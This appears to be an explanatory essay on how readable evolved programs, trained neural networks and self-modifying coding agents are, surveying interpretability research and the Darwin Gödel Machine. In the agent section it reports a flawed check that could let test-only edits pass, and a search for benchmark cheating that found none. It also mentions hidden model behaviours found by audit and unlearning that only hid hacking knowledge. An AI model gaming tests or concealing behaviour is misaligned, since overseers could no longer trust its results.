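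This made the circuit's success puzzling. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the fast one. The circuit seemed to do nothing during a high pulse, yet it could classify even a single pulse by its length, and it settled on the correct output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending.

The two researchers looked for hidden activity in several ways. They measured power consumption, which fell to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working but never revealed any activity. They built a detector from two of the chip's cells to catch signals too brief to observe otherwise, and it caught none. They also simulated the circuit and built a copy from separate chips, but neither could do the task.

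A useful clue came from the circuit's ancestors. The earliest one that responded to the input's frequency at all produced an output that oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. That ancestor's immediate predecessor couldn't distinguish the tones, but the two had identical logic diagrams, so the difference between them had to involve something the diagrams left out.

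They saw similar oscillations inside the final circuit, which helped them explain most of how it works. In the first 100 nanoseconds after a pulse, one part of the circuit oscillates differently depending on the pulse's length, and the other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The circuit depends on the delays in the connections between these parts. The unconnected cells lie on or beside those connections, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

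The researchers couldn't explain how the length of a pulse leaves a trace in an inactive circuit. They guessed that a small electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip, and they ruled out several other explanations, including heat from the circuit itself.

This partial explanation still helped the researchers judge whether the circuit would keep working. Some simple systems behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change because of their own dynamics. Thompson's algorithm tested each candidate for only five seconds, so it could not have screened out a circuit like that. But the loops return to the same frozen state every time the input goes high, so problems have little opportunity to build up from one cycle to the next. The researchers therefore judged long-term failure of this kind highly unlikely.

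That judgement seems reasonable, but the reset they rely on resets only the logic. The unexplained trace is physical and survives the reset, at least for the length of a pulse. The argument also doesn't cover ageing or changes in temperature.

Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of the 6502 chip. Thompson and his colleague had much worse access to their evolved circuit but got further in explaining it, because they knew how chips work and could test specific guesses about this circuit.

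### Programs with every line visible

An evolved program can be hard to explain even when its full text is available. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. It's easy to explain why this works. The first two steps move the largest number to position 3, and the last step sorts the other two.

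Researchers had a network that sorted 16 numbers with 65 comparisons in 1962, one with 63 in 1964, and one with 60 by the end of 1969. Most of the short networks began with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis started each of the 65,536 networks in his initial population with those and filled in the rest at random. The best network that evolved had 65 comparisons.

He also let the tests evolve. A set of test cases scored points whenever a network failed to sort them, so tests that exposed common mistakes spread through their own population. This kept the networks from settling on the same imperfect solution, and the best one had 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

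In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but "couldn't explain how they worked". He suspected that there might be no explanation for why a particular sequence of instructions put numbers in order, and compared the programs to the fully mapped roundworm.

He could still be certain that a network worked. If a network correctly sorts every possible sequence of 0s and 1s, it will correctly sort any numbers, so 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, tests are enough to show that a 16-input network never fails. He could then predict the network's output perfectly without explaining how it worked, but few programs have such a convenient test.

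Hillis's experience is weaker evidence that no explanation exists. His 1990 paper is about finding short networks and reports no serious attempt to explain the winning ones. About half of the 61 comparisons also started as a pattern people had found.

Hillis's programs and Thompson's circuit were hard to explain for different reasons. The circuit's diagram omitted a physical effect, so its analysts had to measure the chip. The list of comparisons in Hillis's programs already contained everything that affected the result, so measuring his computer would not have helped him. He lacked an explanation of how the comparisons worked together.

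An AI that modifies its own code or weights would mostly resemble Hillis's programs, since digital hardware is meant to hide the quirks of individual chips. A possible exception is the code that engineers evolve for graphics chips and score on speed, which might be fast for reasons specific to one kind of chip.

### Why evolved systems might be readable anyway

Thompson's circuit and Hillis's networks may be unusual. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that evolved complex systems tend to consist of separate parts, which makes them easier to understand.

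He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora puts together stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

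Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora's chance of finishing a ten-part unit without interruption is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row, and his chance of doing so is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 44 in a million. Although Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make one.

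Simon's estimate was rough. If the chance of interruption is p, the average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row is ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1)/p. This comes to about 2.3 million attempts per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, so the true ratio is closer to 2,000. Simon warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology. He argued that evolution can produce a complex system much faster if there are stable intermediate stages.

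Systems built up like this are often what Simon calls nearly decomposable: the components inside each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms will take days to disappear. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

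An observer can understand a system like this without tracking every interaction. It also tends to have a short description, because it usually repeats a few kinds of part in various combinations. Simon accepted von Neumann's suggestion that a structure might be its own simplest description, but only if it had no such repetition.

There are two problems with relying on this argument. First, Simon himself suggested that people may see separable parts everywhere because systems without them "escape our observation and our understanding". Second, an evolutionary algorithm doesn't lose its work as Tempus does. Thompson's algorithm always kept an unchanged copy of the best circuit, so a bad mutation wasted only a five-second test, and the algorithm could make steady progress on a tangled design.

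### When evolution produces modules

Experiments have identified some conditions under which evolved systems do divide into parts. Nadav Kashtan, Uri Alon and others simulated evolution with goals that changed over time but always combined the same sub-problems. The systems evolved separate modules for the sub-problems, and they evolved much faster than systems with a constant goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

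Changing goals don't always make evolved networks more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites that evolved against each other, so their goals kept changing. The gene regulatory networks didn't become more modular under any of the settings tried.

Another condition is a penalty for connections, like the extra energy a brain spends on long-range signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks to decide whether certain patterns were present on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel retina. In half of the runs, the score depended only on correct answers, while in the others, selection also sometimes favoured networks with shorter connections.

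After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with a connection cost had a typical modularity (a measure of how far connections stay within groups) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those evolved without it. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, the network contained one node that gave the correct answer for the left half and another that gave it for the right, so an observer could say what those nodes were for. No network evolved without the cost had such a pair.

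Clune and colleagues also found that networks could do the task perfectly whether or not they were modular, which helps explain why scoring performance alone didn't produce modules. But modular networks adapted much faster to a new task. When the researchers changed the question from whether patterns were present on both sides to whether one was present on either side, the networks that had evolved with a penalty for connections typically needed 3 generations to adjust, and the others needed 65.

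*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to Simon's claim, which was about parts that are themselves made of parts. It found that networks without a connection cost didn't become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. With a cost, they became both modular and hierarchical.

These experiments support a weaker claim than Simon's. Evolution can produce systems with separable parts, but it needs some pressure to do so, which rewarding success at the task may not provide. The networks were also tiny, and modules help explain a system only if an observer can describe what each one does. A self-modifying AI might face such pressure if it worked on many tasks that shared sub-problems, or if its makers penalised it for having more connections.

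### Programs that language models help to evolve

Random changes to a program usually break it. Many engineers now have a language model write the changes instead, and the resulting code looks much like a person's. The developers of FunSearch, an influential 2023 system of this kind, said that its programs tend to be interpretable. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) makes a similar case for evolving programs in mathematics, on the grounds that an expert can examine the code directly.

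*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) tries to explain programs that FunSearch produced for bin packing. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the aim is to fit them into as few bins as possible. A common method, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it.

One program, c12, was for packing items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150. It is a list of 11 conditions on how much space would remain in a bin. Herrmann and Pallez could work out what it does by reading it. If an item would leave 7 units or less in a bin, c12 puts it in one of the bins it would fill most tightly. Otherwise, it chooses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Ten of its lines never make any difference.

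They could also suggest why this method uses about 2% fewer bins than BestFit. No item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less space than that can't take any more. When many more items are coming, it is better to wait for a tight fit than to finish a bin with a lot of wasted space.

Another program, c14, was for 100-unit bins and a different mix of item sizes. It is only a few lines long. It scores each bin using a formula with three fractions, reverses the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly, and then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. The item goes into the bin with the highest result. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to the subtraction, but from there they had to rely on experiments.

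They ran c14 alongside WorstFit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use, and compared the decisions. The two usually chose the same used bin, but c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit didn't. This happened mostly when the item would have left less than about 20 units of space, a threshold that explains most of c14's behaviour although the number 20 appears nowhere in its code. So c14 roughly follows this rule: fill a bin exactly if possible, otherwise use the emptiest used bin if it would have more than 20 units left, and otherwise open a new one.

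Herrmann and Pallez concluded that they had studied c14 much as they would have studied a black box. They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds, one defining a tight fit and one setting the space to leave otherwise. With the best settings, which a laptop could find in minutes, their rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. The opacity of c14 therefore gave it no performance advantage, although they admit that it helped to know in advance that BestFit could be beaten.

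FunSearch used a language model that is now several generations old, and two programs for one problem are a small sample. Still, c14 shows that people can read a few lines of ordinary-looking code and not understand them. It also shows that patient experiments can make such code understandable, and these are easy to do when anyone can run the program thousands of times.

Language models may be able to help people explain evolved programs and circuits. *EvoSpeak* (2025) uses one to turn complicated evolved formulas into plain-language reports. Someone would still have to check the reports, because a plausible account of c14 could easily be wrong about the threshold.

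An evolved program's history can also help explain it, as it did with Thompson's circuit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. The best final program was typically six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in contests, so a person could read all the steps. The researchers sorted the changes into nine types, such as bug fixes and structural changes. The most common was adjusting numerical settings.

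Knowing the type of a change doesn't explain why it helped, and the full records are much messier than the winning lineages. About 30% of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual interface to help people follow this kind of process and intervene in it.

Engineers can also make readability part of the score. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues evolved programs that predicted how people and language models would play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They scored each program on accuracy and on Halstead effort, which estimates how long a programmer would take to understand the code from the number and variety of its symbols.

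The simplest of the most accurate programs were clear enough that the researchers could draw them as diagrams and compare them. Both the program for people and the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept track of which moves had succeeded and predicted the opponent's moves, but the Gemini program used a more sophisticated method of prediction. Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does.

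Halstead effort is also an imperfect measure of readability. It is based on counting symbols, so it could easily have favoured c14, which is only a few lines long, over the 25-line c12, even though Herrmann and Pallez couldn't understand c14 by reading it.

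## How much of a trained neural network can people now explain?

Like artificial evolution, training rewards good results whether or not anyone can understand the resulting network. But it calculates which changes will help instead of trying random ones.

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Before training, its weights are random and its probabilities are useless. The training program runs the model on a passage and measures its error, called the loss, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 3.9 if that probability was 2%, and about 0.1 if it was 90%.

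The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss over trillions of tokens. The weights come to implement a procedure for recalling capital cities without anyone writing it, because the procedure lowers the loss on passages that mention those cities.

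A person can learn almost nothing about how a neural network works by reading its finished weights. A typical artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. If the weight between two neurons is 0.031, the second neuron's total rises by 0.031 for each unit of the first neuron's output. The effect on the model's behaviour depends on what the two neurons track, which depends in turn on thousands of other weights. A neuron's position within its layer is also uninformative, because an engineer could shuffle the layer's neurons, along with their weights, and get the same outputs.

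### How researchers look inside

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network's weights do. They usually begin by running the network on a large amount of text and recording how strongly each neuron responds (its activation). Then they look at the passages that activate each neuron most. If those passages are all about Colorado, the neuron may track Colorado.

Often a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. They can find one by collecting texts with and without the concept and working out which weighted combination of activations best separates the two groups.

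A neuron or direction that tracks a concept may still have no effect on the output, as Jonas and Kording found with some of their chip's transistors. So researchers switch it off, turn it up or replace its value with one from another text, then check whether the output changes as expected.

The last step is to trace how the parts combine. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention layers copy information from the lists of earlier tokens into those of later ones. Layers of neurons between them use each token's list to calculate what to add to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Tracing means finding which additions led to the answer, and what led to those additions.

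### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced some of its answers. The model's neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so the researchers traced units called features instead. These belong to a second network, trained to imitate the model's layers of neurons using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The second network had 30 million features, many more than the model had neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and each is more likely than a neuron to represent one recognisable concept.

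Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have identified the state first and then its capital.

To find out, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the answer and to other features. They discarded the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, had one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". A direct path also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

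The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they swapped those in for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

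This is good evidence that the two-step route exists and affects the answer, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California.

However, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original's activity exactly, so each graph makes up the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention layers' behaviour as given, so it can show what happened to information that the model copied from an earlier word, but not why the model copied from that word.

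The figure of a quarter is also a subjective estimate, based on mostly short prompts and a model several generations old. It doesn't mean that researchers can explain a quarter of the network.

### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The replacement network was a response to a problem that researchers had noticed years earlier. Some neurons in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah studied, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous of these "polysemantic" neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

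The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 million such pairs. If networks work this way, a single neuron means little by itself, and researchers have to work out the combinations before they can explain the network.

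Results from 2023 seemed to confirm this for language models. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model on how easy they were to interpret, and the typical neuron got 0 out of 14. OpenAI researchers could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined, even on their most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped to discover the early examples in InceptionV1, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He has concluded that he and others misread the evidence. He estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. An activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

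Part of his case concerns InceptionV1 itself. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he found that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats and cars. He also retrained the network with newer design features that help its later layers learn, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained versions.

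He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range and found that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a larger one has several for different kinds. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should also have had more of these mixed neurons, but they did not.

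Cammarata argues that most neurons that still seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things started with one thing and gradually extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably think those responses were unrelated.

This explains how the neuron got its responses but doesn't make the neuron much simpler to use in an explanation, since a researcher would still have to know about all its responses. Cammarata says the 90% also depends on judgements about what counts as one thing and how many weak activations to include. He describes the audits as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis.

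In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea more formally on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

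Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of what makes each neuron fire. Given only the description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted for each token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have undone, though only for strong activations. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. They still found some neurons that really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

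Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that tracing a behaviour through ordinary neurons takes about as few units as tracing it through learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. The researchers also retraced the route from city to state to capital, this time without a replacement network.

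In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire, the main focus of earlier studies, and what the neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron in a transformer always adds a multiple of the same fixed set of numbers to the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, so its contribution may be simpler than the range of texts that activate it.

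One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John".

Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a middle layer into a list of words. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of the model.

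Their results depend on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages measurements from many positions in many texts, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They have since built a version that filters out much of the noise. The lens also outputs words, so it could miss a contribution that no word captures.

The 90% and the 1% measure different things, and neither shows that every neuron responds to only one kind of text. The John neuron activates on mixed kinds of text, but what it adds is consistent. The studies suggest that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023, and that the low scores at the time came partly from weaker tools and from looking only at what makes neurons fire.

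### Readable neurons and unexplained networks

Even if every neuron were readable, there might be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons per token. So a full account of how a model produces one token gets longer as models grow, even though it covers a smaller fraction of the model's neurons.

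Facts are also spread across many neurons, so nobody could point to a single neuron that stores a given fact. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so a person could recognise what each of them contributes.

Researchers can also know what a part of a network responds to without knowing how the whole network computes an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. When the model adds 36 and 59, this feature supplies the last digit, other features provide a rough estimate near 92, and together they give 95.

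The same feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication, 1995. The model is apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The researchers could say what the feature does in both places, and altering it changed the year the model predicted. They left open how the model recognises that citations, astronomical tables and tax estimates all call for addition.

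This may be why experts give such different impressions of how much they understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. It also reports that Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because a person can label most of a network's neurons without knowing how they work together.

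testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire work but recalls that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text may not cover those. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

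### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also change the training so that the network is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by limiting connections, much as Clune and colleagues had done with their tiny evolved networks. Gao's team trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

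They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

Gao and colleagues could explain all of the circuit for closing quotation marks, which had 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from that position. This makes the model more likely to produce the matching closing mark. Freezing everything outside the circuit at its average value didn't hurt the model's performance on this task, but removing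 the circuit did.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this explanation that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

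*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. The approach worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models, but it didn't work on ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making a model sparser without making it bigger improves readability but worsens its predictions. Making it bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than large language models have.

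The team also chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and could only partly explain the one that tracks a variable's type. Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the computation needed to train large sparse models. One is to study medium-sized sparse models for patterns that might recur in larger ones. The other is to train a sparse model to mirror an ordinary model on one narrow but important kind of task. There is early evidence that mirroring works, because changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model also changed the quotation mark that its ordinary partner produced. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as von Neumann suspected of the visual brain.

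### Between ordinary code and neural tissue

People can inspect and edit current neural networks about as easily as ordinary code, but explaining how they work is still closer to explaining neural tissue. A programmer who finds a bug in well-written code can usually trace it to particular lines and say what a correction will do. Interpretability researchers can describe many individual neurons, and they can sometimes do something similar to the programmer's tracing for a short answer, but not for a long piece of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even fairly simple answers, which only an enormous graph could describe faithfully.

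However, neural networks are becoming easier to explain, and more quickly than brains are. Opinion about artificial neurons changed in three years, with better tools and newer models but no new kind of network. Researchers can examine a brain under a microscope, but they still have nothing close to a written description of most of its cells.

Some leading teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey mainly cites urgency, because models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These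 changes suggest that the teams don't expect a full explanation soon, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

Partial explanations can still be useful when a model changes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in models before and after further training. They found that the new training reused functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours researchers had hidden in the models. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden it instead of removing it.

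## What can people read when an AI agent rewrites its own code?

The best-known self-modifying agents rewrite the text and ordinary code around their neural networks, but not the networks themselves. The changes are in English and Python, which people can read, so these agents are hard to reconcile with the claim that a self-modifying AI would be as opaque as a brain.

How much a person can read depends on which layer of the system changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to an agent's language model from changes to its scaffold, which it defines to include the agent's memory. The program that trains the model is a third layer.

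| What the AI changes | What a reader sees afterwards | What reading it doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | New or altered sentences in the agent's instructions and notes | How the model will respond to them |
| Scaffold code | Added and deleted lines of code, often with comments and tests | How the model will use the new tools or steps |
| Weights | Two long lists of numbers, old and new | What the changed numbers do |
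| Training code and architecture | A change to the training program or to the network's design | What the retrained network will have learned |

Training code is the part of the system most likely to give a reader false confidence, because a one-line change can be clear to read, yet retraining with it can change every weight in the network. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, published in the German magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) reports that AI has already improved snippets of code that affect how quickly a model trains, although no AI can yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

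Ren and colleagues point out that changes to the scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights. An agent can therefore go through many versions of its scaffold while its weights stay the same.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests, because nobody can prove in practice that most changes to an AI will be beneficial. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats a cycle:

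1. Choose a parent: the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Diagnose a failure: a separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a request that a software engineer could carry out.
3. Edit: the parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
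4. Test: the new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. Archive: the system keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% gets about 0.05, so it is roughly a tenth as likely to be chosen as a parent. If the better agent already has four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. Weak agents are therefore still chosen occasionally, which turned out to be useful, since the best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

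After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real Python projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers made the first agent write all the edits, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements.

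The language models never changed during these runs, so the gains came entirely from code that people can read. Later systems have gained more in the same way. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents compare their failures on different tasks and learn from other agents' attempts. One agent was built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues had described, and editing only its scaffold raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

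Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits are easy to describe. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. One edit let it view a range of lines. Another let it replace a single passage, and returned an error if that passage appeared more than once. A third made it summarise older messages when a conversation became too long for the model.

Another edit dealt with attempts that changed nothing or changed only a project's tests. The new code lists the files the agent modified and checks that at least one of them isn't a test file. If not, it restores the project and tries again, up to three times in all. The agent also wrote tests for this code.

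A programmer could understand this edit in a few minutes and might notice a mistake in it. As first written, the code recognises a test file only if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". Astropy, an astronomy project in SWE-bench, keeps many of its tests in nested folders, so the code would treat those as ordinary source files and accept an attempt that changed only those tests. The edit could still raise the agent's score, because the check works for other projects.

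Zhang and colleagues also read the agents' changes and the logs by hand to check for a simple form of cheating. The model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have suggested code with the answers built in. The researchers found no sign of this.

### What Hyperagents adds

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, which suited only programming tasks and which the agents could not change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does a task and another part, the improver, modifies the whole program, including itself. The improver starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

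The hyperagents could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also improved at tasks other than programming. In one, they predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and their typical accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. The 0% is misleading, because the first agent failed by not answering in the required format. In another task, they designed the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

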